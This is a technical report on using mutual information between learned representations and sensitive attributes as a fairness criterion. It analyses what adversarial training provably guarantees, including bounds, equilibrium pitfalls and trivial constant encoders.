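# Mutual information between representations and sensitive attributes as a fairness criterion: what adversarial training guarantees and what it does not

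## Representations, group fairness and mutual information

Fair representation learning aims to turn records about people into vectors from which a sensitive attribute, such as gender or age band, cannot be predicted. Later models make their decisions from these vectors instead of the raw records. Researchers often state the goal in terms of mutual information, which is zero exactly when two variables are statistically independent. They often use adversarial training, in which the model that produces the vectors competes against a second model trained to predict the attribute from them. The field goes back to 2013 and remains active. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) places fair representation learning methods among the most prominent ones for reducing bias, and *FairEnc* (2026) minimises mutual information in a system that detects glaucoma, an eye disease, from images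 and text.

Suppose a website has a button labelled "Please ignore my gender when recommending movies". In *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, Bose and Hamilton (2019) take it as uncontroversial that a user who presses it expects the same recommendations whatever their gender. They translate this expectation into a statistical requirement that the score the system gives each film be independent of the user's gender. This translation is a choice, because "I would have got the same list as a man" is a claim about one person, while independence is a property of a whole population of users. Engineers can define and test independence, though, and most of the literature works with it.

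### The variables, and why deleting a column fails

X is the data about a person, such as film ratings or the income, job history and address on a loan application. A is the sensitive attribute, which here is either 0 or 1. An encoder is a function that turns X into a vector Z, called the representation or embedding. Y is the true label to be predicted, such as whether the applicant will repay. A downstream predictor takes Z and outputs a prediction Ŷ, where Ŷ = 1 is the positive decision, such as granting a loan or an interview. Information therefore flows in one direction, X → Z → Ŷ.

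Deleting gender from the inputs X can still leave a large gap between a classifier's predictions for men and women. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) describes an example from an earlier analysis of census records. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women in the data had high incomes, a gap of 0.19. When a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, predicted who had a high income using gender as an input, the gap in its predictions was 0.34. Without gender, the gap was still 0.28, nearly 50% larger than in the data.

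When the sensitive attribute is removed from a dataset, other columns can still reveal it. For example, an address can indicate race where neighbourhoods are segregated. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such substitutes "redundant encodings" and dismiss "fairness through unawareness", the policy of ignoring the attribute, as ineffective because of them. Columns that each predict the attribute weakly can also predict it well together. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other have a feature, guessing the group from that feature succeeds 60% of the time. A majority vote among 25 such features, independent of each other within each group, succeeds about 85% of the time, and a vote among 101 succeeds about 98% of the time.

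In recommender systems, the sensitive attribute may not be in the input data, so it can't be removed from it. Bose and Hamilton trained a model on MovieLens-1M, a public set of about a million film ratings by 6,040 users. The model never received anyone's gender. It learned a vector for each user by fitting that user's ratings. A new classifier could then predict gender from the finished vectors with an AUC of 0.712. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The classifier's predictions were well short of certain, but they show that the vectors contained information about gender learned from film ratings.

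### Three definitions of group fairness

Independence between a decision and a group is only one of several things that people mean by fairness towards groups. Three definitions matter here.

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires the same rate of positive decisions in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

Equalised odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires equal rates among people who share the same true label, and so equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

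P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Calibration within groups applies to a predictor that outputs a score R between 0 and 1, and requires that among the people in any group who receive the score r, a share r really are positive:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and group a.

The parity gap measures violations of demographic parity as the absolute difference between the two sides of the first equation.

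In the census data, the base rates, meaning the shares of each group whose true label is positive, were 30% and 11%. A predictor that labelled everyone correctly would satisfy equalised odds and calibration but have a demographic parity gap of 0.19. Although demographic parity ignores Y, it has some basis in law. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80% rule, which compares hiring rates across groups.

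### Measuring dependence in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain somebody is about A before seeing anything:

H(A) = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a), summed over the values a.

With two groups of equal size this comes to 1 bit, and if everyone belongs to the same group it is 0. Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing Z:

H(A | Z) = Σ P(z) H(A | Z = z), summed over the values z.

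For a continuous vector the sum becomes an integral. Mutual information is the difference between the two, the average reduction in uncertainty about A that comes from seeing Z:

I(Z;A) = H(A) − H(A | Z).

Mutual information is symmetric in its two arguments and cannot exceed H(A). It is never negative, and it equals zero if and only if Z and A are independent, which makes it usable as a fairness criterion. With natural logarithms in place of log₂, the unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

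In a case small enough to work out by hand, the two groups are equally large and Z is a single bit that equals 1 for 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0.

- Before seeing Z: H(A) = 1 bit.
- Half of all people have Z = 1, and 60% of those belong to group 1. Of the people with Z = 0, 60% belong to group 0. The remaining uncertainty is therefore the same in both cases.
- That uncertainty is H(A | Z) = −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971 bits.
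- The difference is I(Z;A) = 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits, or 0.020 nats.

With I(Z;A) at only 0.03 bits, a lender who approves exactly the people with Z = 1 still has a parity gap of 0.2. Small non-zero values therefore need separate analysis, which comes later. Zero is easier to interpret. Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* that if I(Z;A) = 0, no predictor of the attribute from Z can do better than chance.

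Fairness definitions can also be written in terms of mutual information. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) expresses demographic parity as I(Ŷ;A) = 0, and equalised odds as the same condition imposed separately among people with Y = 0 and people with Y = 1. Both conditions apply to the prediction Ŷ, whereas the criterion in this report applies to the representation Z, so we need a result that links Z to Ŷ.

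### Zero information in the representation gives demographic parity

The connection is the data-processing inequality, a standard result which says that no computation on Z can yield more information about A than Z already held. Suppose that a downstream predictor computes Ŷ from Z alone, perhaps with the help of random numbers of its own. Anyone who already knows Z then learns nothing further about A from seeing Ŷ, so I(Ŷ;A | Z) = 0. Now expand the information that Z and Ŷ jointly carry about A in both possible orders:

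I(Z;A) + I(Ŷ;A | Z) = I(Ŷ;A) + I(Z;A | Ŷ).

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right cannot be negative. Hence

I(Ŷ;A) ≤ I(Z;A).

If I(Z;A) = 0, then I(Ŷ;A) = 0 by the data processing inequality, so Ŷ and A are independent and both groups receive positive decisions at the same rate, which is demographic parity. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) uses a more general form of the inequality, which covers a family of distances between the two groups' distributions.

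The proof requires no assumptions about Y or the predictor's architecture, so it covers credit and advertising models alike, including those designed to discriminate. The converse also holds, which makes zero mutual information equivalent to demographic parity for every predictor on Z. To see this, suppose that every predictor on Z satisfies demographic parity. For any set of vectors, this includes the predictor that outputs 1 exactly when Z falls in that set, so Z must fall there equally often in both groups. Since this is true of every set, Z has the same distribution in both groups, and therefore I(Z;A) = 0.

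The guarantee requires that the predictor use Z alone. A lender who adds the applicant's address to the vector, or sets a different threshold for each group, breaks the chain X → Z → Ŷ. Even an extra input that is independent of A can undo the guarantee. Let W be a fair coin flip stored in another file, and let the encoder output A when the coin shows heads and 1 − A when it shows tails. Z and W are then each independent of A, but together they determine A exactly. The example is contrived, but companies do merge data from several sources, and the guarantee does not cover predictions made from the merged data.

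### Why constrain the representation and not the prediction

Constraining a representation, rather than a decision, makes sense when one party holds the data and another builds the model. A company that makes one decision with one model could constrain that decision directly. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) describes a data owner who sells data to a prediction vendor, who in turn sells predictions to, say, an advertiser. The owner cannot supervise what the vendor builds. An "indifferent" vendor wants accuracy and does not care whether the result is fair, while an "adversarial" vendor tries to discriminate. If the owner releases only vectors that would prevent an adversarial vendor from discriminating, an indifferent vendor cannot discriminate by accident, because the adversarial vendor already achieves the largest gap between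 groups that the vectors permit.

Song and colleagues also consider an owner who must release data before knowing what tasks it will be used for. Luo and colleagues extend the argument to general-purpose representations from language models such as BERT and GPT-4, which many parties use to build their own text classifiers. They hold the producer of the representation responsible for fairness, and they call a representation fair only if the parity gap stays below a chosen threshold for every downstream model and every downstream task. When the threshold is zero, this is again the condition I(Z;A) = 0.

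Bose and Hamilton give a more practical reason. A recommender may have to score millions of user-film pairs, and enforcing independence on each score separately is intractable. If every score depends on the user only through the user's vector, a single independence constraint on that vector covers all the scores.

In 2012, Kamishima and colleagues instead estimated the mutual information between the prediction and the sensitive attribute, which they named the prejudice index. They added it as a penalty to the loss of a logistic regression, with a weight that sets how much accuracy to give up for fairness. By the data-processing inequality, driving I(Z;A) to zero also drives I(Ŷ;A) to zero for every predictor computed from Z, but driving I(Ŷ;A) to zero for one predictor does not force I(Z;A) to zero. For example, suppose a vector has one entry for work experience and one for gender, and the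 two are unrelated in the population. A hiring model that uses only the first entry has no parity gap, but another firm that receives the same vectors can still read gender from the second.

Kamishima and colleagues recognised this distinction, using the term "latent prejudice" for a dependence between the sensitive attribute and the other features that does not affect the decision. They noted that removing it would mean making the features themselves independent of the attribute, and set the problem aside on the grounds that few laws require this. Their position still seems reasonable for an organisation that controls its own single decision, because constraining only the decision is a weaker requirement and leaves the model more information to use.

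The weaker constraint is also far easier to measure. When Ŷ and A each take two values, estimating their mutual information requires only a four-cell table of counts. Monnier and colleagues extend the 2012 method to several sensitive attributes at once and to decisions with more than two outcomes. They still estimate mutual information by counting within each batch of training examples, and say they do so partly to avoid adversarial training. A vector of fifty real numbers cannot be tabulated this way, so constraining Z requires another way to detect dependence, and that need shaped the early history of the field.

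### From prototypes to adversaries

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, avoided the difficulty by keeping Z discrete. Their method learns a limited number of prototypes, which are points in the same space as the data, and assigns each person to one at random, with higher probability for nearer prototypes. The loss has three weighted terms. The first sums the differences between the two groups' average probabilities of being assigned to each prototype, the second measures how well the prototypes reconstruct the original data, and the third measures how well they predict the label. Zemel and colleagues argue that when the first term is small, the mutual information between prototype and group is small too. They also adopted an arrangement from earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, in which an impartial party builds the mapping and a vendor may use only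 its output. Their stated aim was to lose all information about group membership while keeping as much other information as possible. Whether both are possible without losing accuracy depends on how closely the label is tied to the group.

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, replaced the prototypes with the output of a neural network. Because there was no longer a short list of prototypes to compare, they trained another network, the adversary, to predict the sensitive attribute from the representation, and used its success as the measure of dependence. The encoder learns to make the adversary fail while still letting a decoder reconstruct the data and a predictor predict the label. Training alternates between a step for the adversary and a step for the other networks. Edwards and Storkey acknowledged that this is a heuristic with no guarantee of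 convergence. They reported statistically significant improvements over the prototype method in most comparisons on census data, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and on hospital readmission data, with race as the sensitive attribute.

The idea of training one network against another predates Edwards and Storkey, who trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work on representations whose components cannot predict one another. Their direct inspiration was domain adaptation, where the aim is a representation that does not reveal which of two data sources an example came from. Group fairness poses nearly the same problem, with groups in place of sources. They borrowed the alternating training from the generative adversarial networks of Ian Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), in which a generator produces artificial data and a discriminator is trained to distinguish it from real data.

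None of this early work on fairness proved that adversarial training ends with zero mutual information. Song and colleagues showed in 2018 that several of the existing methods, including those of Zemel and colleagues and of Edwards and Storkey, approximately solve the same problem, which is to keep as much information about X as possible while holding I(Z;A) below a limit. In 2019, Bose and Hamilton adapted a result of Goodfellow and colleagues about generators and discriminators by replacing "real or artificial" with a binary sensitive attribute. They proved that I(Z;A) goes to zero as the weight on the adversary grows, provided that the adversary is always optimal.

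## The adversarial game and the proof that information goes to zero

Bose and Hamilton's theorem concerns an encoder and a discriminator trained on one shared loss. The discriminator D takes a user's vector z and a possible value a of the sensitive attribute, and outputs D(z, a), a number between 0 and 1 that serves as its probability for that value. Bose and Hamilton print the loss for one training example, such as one user's rating of one film, as

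L = L_task + λ · Σ log D(z, a), summed over all values a.

L_task measures how badly the model predicts the rating, and λ is the regularisation weight. Training alternates between T small updates to the encoder that lower L, with the discriminator frozen, and T′ updates to the discriminator that raise L, with the encoder frozen. Bose and Hamilton made five discriminator updates for every encoder update and set λ to 1,000 in most experiments. Researchers still train this way. For example, *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) uses an adversarial baseline that makes a chosen number of discriminator updates before each predictor update.

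Theorem 1 of Bose and Hamilton covers a single binary attribute and has four premises:

- The encoder and the discriminator have enough capacity, meaning that they can represent whatever functions the argument needs.
- T′ is large enough for the discriminator to reach its optimum against the current encoder.
- The encoder minimises L with the discriminator fixed.
- λ goes to infinity.

The theorem's conclusion is that I(Z;A) goes to zero. Its proof is a footnote adapting Proposition 2 of *Generative Adversarial Nets* by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014). The footnote omits several steps, and the theorem is false for the loss as printed.

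### Correcting the printed loss

The sum as printed runs over every value of the attribute, including the one the user does not have. For binary gender and a discriminator whose two probabilities add up to 1, the sum is log d + log(1 − d), where d = D(z, 1), so it does not depend on the user's actual gender. For every user and every vector, its maximum is −1.386, at d = 1/2, whether the encoder conceals gender or outputs it outright. Raising λ therefore does nothing to reduce the information about gender in the representation.

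The theorem needs the log-probability of the value that the user really has, a_u:

L = L_task + λ · log D(z, a_u), with D(z, 0) + D(z, 1) = 1.

The adversarial term appears in this form in two earlier papers. *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* (Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer, 2016) used it to make classifiers in particle physics insensitive to unknown experimental conditions. *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2017) used it for fair classification, translation and face recognition.

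Bose and Hamilton's error is probably only in the notation. The run commands for their code, *Flexible Fairness Constraints*, include an option called "use_cross_entropy", and cross-entropy is the negative log-probability of the observed value. Their trained vectors also lost most of their information about gender, which we would not expect from training on the printed loss. Such slips are easy to make when two objectives are opposed. *RESFL* (2025), a method for training one model across many devices without pooling their data, has a similar guarantee, but the signs in its printed formula are reversed, so the attribute classifier maximises its own error.

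### Information over a population of users

Bose and Hamilton's theorem is meaningful only if u is a user drawn at random, so that I(Z;A) is a single number for the whole population. They instead state the limit of I(z_u; a_u) for every user u. A single user's vector and gender are both constants, and the mutual information between two constants is zero even before training, however easily the gender can be predicted from the vector.

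The way of drawing users matters as well. Bose and Hamilton's loss has one term per rating, so a user with 500 ratings enters it ten times as often as a user with 50. Independence in a population weighted by activity does not imply independence when each person counts once. Suppose the vectors are single digits and the users are as follows:

| Users | Ratings each | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| 10 women | 1 | 0 |
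| 1 woman | 10 | 1 |
| 1 man | 10 | 0 |
| 10 men | 1 | 1 |

Each gender has vector 0 in half of its ratings, and I(Z;A) = 0 when computed over ratings. But guessing gender from the vector still gives the right answer for 20 of the 22 users.

A finite list of users causes another difficulty. For the film data, Bose and Hamilton's base encoder is a lookup table with a separate vector for each of the 6,040 users. If the final vectors all differ, each one identifies a user and therefore a gender, so I(Z;A) over those 6,040 people equals its maximum, H(A). A discriminator with unlimited capacity could memorise the list. I(Z;A) would then be zero only if men and women shared exactly the same vectors in the same proportions. Treating the users as a sample from a larger population is more useful, with the optimal discriminator defined as the one that predicts best for that population. Goodfellow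 and colleagues warn that training a discriminator to completion on a finite dataset would make it overfit to chance patterns in the sample.

### The proof

Averaged over the population, the corrected loss is

J = L_task + λ · E[log D(Z, A)],

where L_task is now the average task loss and E denotes an average. Logarithms are natural, so information comes out in nats.

Hold the encoder fixed and consider everyone who has the same vector z. Let p be the share of them who belong to group 1, and let d be the discriminator's probability for group 1. Its average log-probability over these people is

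p log d + (1 − p) log(1 − d).

The derivative with respect to d is p/d − (1 − p)/(1 − d), which is zero at d = p. The function is concave, so this is the maximum. If p is 0.7, an output of 0.7 scores −0.611, while 0.5 scores −0.693 and 0.9 scores −0.764. The optimal discriminator therefore outputs the true conditional probability p(a | z) at every vector z that occurs. Gibbs' inequality gives the same result for attributes with more than two values.

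Now substitute this discriminator into J. The average of log p(A | Z) is −H(A | Z), by the definition of conditional entropy, and −H(A | Z) = I(Z;A) − H(A). Hence

max over D of J = L_task + λ · I(Z;A) − λ · H(A).

The last term depends only on the group sizes, which the encoder cannot change. So the encoder minimises its task loss plus λ times the mutual information when the discriminator is optimal.

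It remains to compare the best encoder with a constant encoder, which gives everyone the same vector. A constant encoder carries no information about A, so apart from the fixed term −λ · H(A) its total loss is just its task loss, L_const. The best encoder cannot do worse:

L_task + λ · I(Z;A) ≤ L_const.

Let L_min be the lowest task loss that any encoder can reach. Since L_task is at least L_min,

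I(Z;A) ≤ (L_const − L_min) / λ.

The numerator does not depend on λ, so as long as it is finite, the information goes to zero at least as fast as 1/λ as λ grows.

Neither Bose and Hamilton nor Goodfellow and colleagues state this bound. The argument is the standard one for penalty methods, which replace a strict constraint with a penalty for violating it and then increase the penalty.

The proof requires an optimal discriminator but little of the encoder. The encoder only has to be able to produce a constant, which a network can usually do by setting its last layer of weights to zero. The encoder does not have to be optimal either. The proof uses only the fact that its total loss is no higher than L_const, and if the loss exceeds L_const by ε, the bound becomes (L_const − L_min + ε)/λ. Any discriminator other than the optimal one has a lower average log-probability, so the encoder's penalty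 understates the true information, and a low loss no longer implies that I(Z;A) is small.

The same comparison works with any encoder that has I(Z;A) = 0, not only the constant one. Let L_inv be the lowest task loss among these encoders. The optimal encoder then satisfies I(Z;A) ≤ (L_inv − L_min)/λ, which is at least as tight as the bound from the constant encoder. If removing all information about the attribute does not raise the lowest achievable task loss, so that L_inv = L_min, the optimal encoder has I(Z;A) = 0 at every positive λ.

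### The bound in numbers

Three common task losses give simple values for the numerator.

With a binary label and logarithmic loss, the predictor can still output the base rate when the encoder is constant, so L_const is at most log 2, or 0.693 nats, which equals one bit. L_min is at least zero, so the difference between them is at most one bit, and I(Z;A) is at most 1/λ bits.

Bose and Hamilton used a max-margin loss, max(0, 1 − s(true) + s(false)), on the knowledge graph Freebase15k-237 and on a record of who commented where on Reddit. This loss compares the score of a real link with the score of a false one. It equals 1 if the encoder makes all the scores equal, and it can never fall below 0, so the bound is 1/λ nats, or 1.44/λ bits.

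The loss for film ratings was the negative log-probability of the rating. With five possible ratings, a model with no information about them can give each one probability 1/5, for a loss of log 5, which is 1.61 nats or 2.32 bits. The bound on the mutual information is therefore 2.32/λ bits.

| λ | Binary label, log loss | Max-margin loss | Five ratings, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1.44 bits | 2.32 bits |
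| 10 | 0.1 | 0.144 | 0.232 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0144 | 0.0232 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0014 | 0.0023 |

A binary attribute has at most 1 bit of entropy, so the first row rules nothing out. λ must exceed about 34, 50 and 80 respectively to bring the bound below 0.029 bits, the amount in the earlier lender example, where the parity gap is 0.2.

These figures describe an ideal optimum, and real training can end far from it. On Freebase15k-237, a new classifier could still predict the attributes with an AUC of about 0.8. That is much higher than 0.0014 bits of mutual information would allow, so at least one of the proof's premises must have been false.

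The bound can also be far above the true information. Suppose two groups are equally large and the task is to predict A itself, with logarithmic loss. The task loss in bits is 1 − I(Z;A), so adding the penalty λ · I(Z;A) gives a total of 1 + (λ − 1) · I(Z;A). The best encoder therefore preserves A completely when λ < 1 and removes all information about it when λ > 1. At λ = 2 the true information is zero, but the bound still allows half a bit.

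### What "equilibrium" means here

Bose and Hamilton describe their result as a property of the equilibrium of a minimax game. In game theory, equilibrium usually means a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other's strategy stays fixed. If equilibrium is read this way, the premise that the encoder minimises L "with D fixed" can lead to the wrong answer.

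Suppose that the encoder outputs the attribute itself, Z = A, and that the discriminator gives probability 0.99 to the correct value. Leave the task loss aside and let the encoder do as well as it can against this frozen discriminator, with two equally large groups:

| Encoder | Average log D, discriminator frozen | Average log D, discriminator retrained | I(Z;A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = A | −0.01 | 0 | 1 bit |
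| Z = 1 − A | −4.61 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Z = coin flip | −2.31 | −0.69 | 0 |

The encoder does best against the frozen discriminator by swapping the two codes, which makes the discriminator confidently wrong but preserves all the information about the sensitive attribute. Once the discriminator has learned the new code, the encoder can swap back, and this cycle can repeat indefinitely. Choosing the code by coin flip is the encoder's best strategy only when its score already includes the discriminator's best response.

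The proof therefore needs a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader (the encoder) moves first, knowing that the follower (the discriminator) will make the best reply. *Taming GANs with Lookahead-Minmax* (2020) defines both this equilibrium and Nash's, and *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) proposes the Stackelberg equilibrium as a suitable one for generative adversarial networks (GANs). In practice, GANs do not seem to settle at Nash equilibria. In *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) trained three kinds of GAN on two image datasets, then froze each discriminator and kept training the generator. In all six cases, the generator's loss fell quickly while its images lost their quality completely, which resembles the swapped codes. They also proved that some GAN games have no Nash equilibrium, such as one in which a linear generator that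 cannot stretch its input has to imitate a normal distribution wider than that input.

Alternating training can still follow the true objective, L_task + λ · I(Z;A), if the encoder's steps are small. When the discriminator is optimal, a small change to the encoder changes the loss by the same amount, to first order, whether the discriminator stays fixed or is re-optimized. A small encoder step that lowers the loss against the fixed discriminator therefore also lowers the true objective. For this reason, in theory, each round should have many discriminator updates and few encoder updates.

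### What comes from generative adversarial networks

Write p_data for the distribution of the real data in a GAN, p_g for that of the generator's artificial data, and D(x) for the discriminator's probability that an example x is real. The two networks compete over the value

V = E[log D(x)] over real data + E[log(1 − D(x))] over artificial data.

Goodfellow and colleagues prove three results about this game. The optimal discriminator for a fixed generator is p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)) (Proposition 1). With this discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distributions of the real and artificial data, so it reaches its minimum only when the two distributions are equal (Theorem 1). If the discriminator reaches its optimum at every training step and the generator's distribution, p_g, improves in sufficiently small steps, p_g converges to p_data (Proposition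 2).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It compares each of them with their average, m = (p₀ + p₁)/2:

JSD(p₀, p₁) = ½ Σ p₀ log(p₀/m) + ½ Σ p₁ log(p₁/m).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero when the distributions are the same and log 2 when they do not overlap. *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (Biau, Sangnier and colleagues, 2018) later treats these results more carefully and proves that the optimal discriminator is unique, provided that p_g is positive almost everywhere.

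To apply this to fairness, let p₀ and p₁ be the distributions of Z in the two groups. If the groups are equally large, p(A = 1 | z) = p₁(z) / (p₀(z) + p₁(z)), which is Proposition 1 with groups in place of real and artificial data. The average log-probability in the fairness game is half of V, so its maximum is JSD(p₀, p₁) − log 2. The proof above gave I(Z;A) − H(A) for the same quantity, and H(A) is log 2 for balanced groups. Therefore

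I(Z;A) = JSD(p₀, p₁).

In the earlier example, where Z = 1 for 60% of one group and 40% of the other, both sides equal 0.020 nats. For groups of unequal size, the two factors of 1/2 in the definition become the groups' shares of the population, and m becomes the overall distribution of Z.

Proposition 1 and Theorem 1 thus supply the middle step of the fairness proof, from an optimal discriminator to mutual information. Neither involves a task loss or a weight λ, so the limit as λ grows must come from the penalty argument. Proposition 2, the one Bose and Hamilton cite, is harder to transfer.

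### Why convergence of training does not follow

Goodfellow and colleagues prove Proposition 2 by convexity. For any fixed discriminator, V is convex in p_g. A maximum of convex functions is also convex, so the maximum of V over discriminators is convex in p_g, and any local minimum is global. Its only minimum is at p_data, so small downhill steps lead there.

In a GAN, the distribution of real data is a fixed target. An encoder produces the vectors of both groups, so every update changes both p₀ and p₁. I(Z;A) is still a convex function of P(z | x), the probabilities with which the encoder assigns vectors to people. But there is no longer a unique target, because the information is zero whenever p₀ and p₁ are equal, whatever distribution they share, even if the encoder maps everyone to the same vector.

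The task loss is a bigger obstacle to convexity. With a fixed predictor, the average task loss is linear in P(z | x), so the total stays convex. In practice, engineers train the predictor together with the encoder, so the relevant loss is the minimum over all predictors. A minimum over linear functions is concave, and adding it to the total can create false minima and other stopping points.

Suppose each person's data include a bit B, unrelated to A, and the task is to predict B. The encoders Z = B and Z = 1 − B are both perfect, because a predictor can learn either code. Halfway between them is an encoder that outputs B half the time and 1 − B half the time, so Z is pure noise and the task loss is 0.693 nats. The loss is not convex in the encoder, because it is zero at both ends of this line and positive in the middle. A larger λ does not change this, because I(Z;A) is zero all along the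 line. The slope is also zero at the midpoint, because the best predictor there ignores Z, and with that predictor small changes to the encoder do not affect the loss. Training that started exactly at the midpoint would stay there, although a small push would dislodge it.

The same structure appears in the privacy funnel, the problem of releasing data that are as informative as possible while revealing little about a private variable. Huang and El Gamal (2024), in *An Efficient Difference-of-Convex Solver for Privacy Funnel*, write the objective as one convex function minus another and repeatedly replace the concave part with a straight-line approximation. They prove that their method converges to a stationary point, where the slope is zero, but acknowledge that this point may not be the best solution.

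Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard*, proved that finding the minimum of I(Z;A) − β · I(X;Z), in the notation used here, is hard in general. With β = 1/λ, this is the adversarial objective for an encoder whose task is to let a decoder reconstruct X under logarithmic loss. When β is at least 1, so that λ is at most 1, releasing X unchanged is optimal. When β is between 0 and 1, as it is in the theorem about large λ, the problem is NP-hard for every fixed rational β, so no algorithm can solve all cases in polynomial time unless P = NP.

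This result has limited practical meaning because it concerns the worst case, and the private variable in the proof has very many values, whereas gender in these datasets has two. The proof also rules out only very precise approximations, with an error on the order of one over the square of the number of distinct records. Bruno and Vaccaro leave open whether rougher approximations are also hard.

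The 1/λ bound holds despite non-convexity, because it applies to any encoder whose total loss is at most L_const. Training can get stuck at a poor solution and still satisfy it. However, the vectors may then lose useful information, and the encoder can perform much worse on the task than necessary. Non-convexity also means that training isn't guaranteed to find an encoder that meets the bound. Louppe and colleagues said of their own version that convergence with a finite number of adversary steps "remains to be proven". *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) cites the instabilities of adversarial learning as a reason to develop other methods.

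### The three-player version

Two years before Bose and Hamilton, Xie and colleagues had derived most of the proof, with the predictor as an explicit third player. Their encoder receives the sensitive attribute as an input alongside X, because knowing the attribute can help to remove it. In translation, for instance, an encoder that knows which language a sentence is in can tell whether "gift" means a present, as in English, or poison, as in German. The encoder and the predictor M together minimise, and the discriminator maximises,

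E[γ log D(A | Z) − log M(Y | Z)],

where γ plays the role of λ. Using Lagrange multipliers to keep the probabilities summing to 1, Xie and colleagues show that the optimal discriminator outputs p(a | z) and the optimal predictor outputs p(y | z). Substituting both leaves the encoder to minimise

H(Y | Z) − γ · H(A | Z).

This is the result of the second step above, with H(Y | Z) as the task loss. Louppe and colleagues had derived a similar expression in 2016 for an adversary whose input is a classifier's output score rather than an internal representation.

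Xie and colleagues keep γ finite and do not claim that the information always vanishes. They distinguish two kinds of equilibrium. If the attribute is irrelevant to the task, as lighting is to the identity of a face, they expect a "win-win" equilibrium, in which the encoder removes the attribute without making the label harder to predict, and the value of γ makes no difference. If the attribute and the label are related, the two entropy terms conflict and γ sets the balance between them.

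The win-win case requires L_inv = L_min, which their criterion, that Y and A are independent, does not ensure. Suppose faces are recognisable in bright light and invisible in the dark, and lighting is unrelated to identity. The best predictor is confident about bright photographs and unsure about dark ones, so a representation that supports it must reveal something about the lighting. Louppe and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with two classes of points. An unknown condition, independent of the class, moved one class nearer to or further from the other, and no classifier could be both optimal and independent of that condition.

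For a finite γ, comparison with a constant encoder still gives a limit. The constant encoder's task loss is H(Y), and H(Y | Z) = H(Y) − I(Z;Y), so the optimal encoder satisfies

I(Z;A) ≤ I(Z;Y) / γ.

In other words, the vectors contain at most 1/γ times as much information about the attribute as about the label. Xie and colleagues set γ to 1 in their fairness experiments, so the vectors can contain as much information about gender or age as about the outcome. They set γ to 2 for face recognition, with 38 people and five lighting conditions. Identity has at most log 38 = 3.64 nats of entropy, so the limit on information about lighting can be as high as 1.82 nats, which is more than the maximum entropy of five lighting conditions, 1.61 nats. A classifier could still identify the lighting from their vectors 57% of the time, down from 96% with the original images.

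## Constant outputs and other representations with zero information

Directly after their theorem, Bose and Hamilton note that trivial solutions exist as λ goes to infinity, such as an encoder that outputs a constant. Such an encoder has I(Z;A) = 0 and gives demographic parity for every predictor. In a film recommender, it would assign the same vector to every user. The model could still learn that some films get higher ratings than others, but it would recommend the same films to everyone. If a user pressed the "Please ignore my gender" button, the system would ignore their gender, but also everything else about them.

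The theorem's proof uses a constant encoder as a benchmark, but the theorem does not imply that training produces one. The outcome of training depends on the data and on whether the task loss is absent or only outweighed.

### Dropping the task loss and outweighing it

Without L_task, training minimises I(Z;A) alone, so all encoders with I(Z;A) = 0 have the same loss. A constant, random noise and a vector that keeps everything in the data unrelated to A therefore score equally well, although only the vector is useful.

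A task loss and a finite λ break the tie between invariant encoders, those with zero information about A, because their total losses then differ by the difference in their task losses. Let L_inv be the lowest task loss among them. The optimal encoder's total loss cannot exceed L_inv, so its task loss is at most L_inv at every λ, and its information about A shrinks at least as fast as 1/λ. If X and Z take finitely many values, the optimal encoders therefore approach invariant ones, whose task loss is at least L_inv, so the optimal task loss approaches L_inv. A constant encoder can be the limit only if no invariant encoder does better at the task.

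In practice, a very large λ can have nearly the same effect as dropping the task loss. At λ = 1,000, an improvement of 0.1 nats on the task justifies only 0.0001 nats of extra information about A. A discriminator trained on small batches probably cannot measure information that precisely, so its errors may influence training more than the task loss does.

### When the constant is the only choice

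Suppose X is a single bit that equals 1 for 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, and the encoder receives X but not A. Take any output z, and let q₁ and q₀ be the probabilities that the encoder produces it when X = 1 and when X = 0. Then

P(z | A = 1) = 0.6 q₁ + 0.4 q₀,

P(z | A = 0) = 0.4 q₁ + 0.6 q₀.

The difference is 0.2 (q₁ − q₀), which is zero only if q₁ = q₀. If Z is independent of A, then q₁ = q₀ for every z, so Z is also independent of X. The encoder can therefore output only a constant or random noise, neither of which helps with any task.

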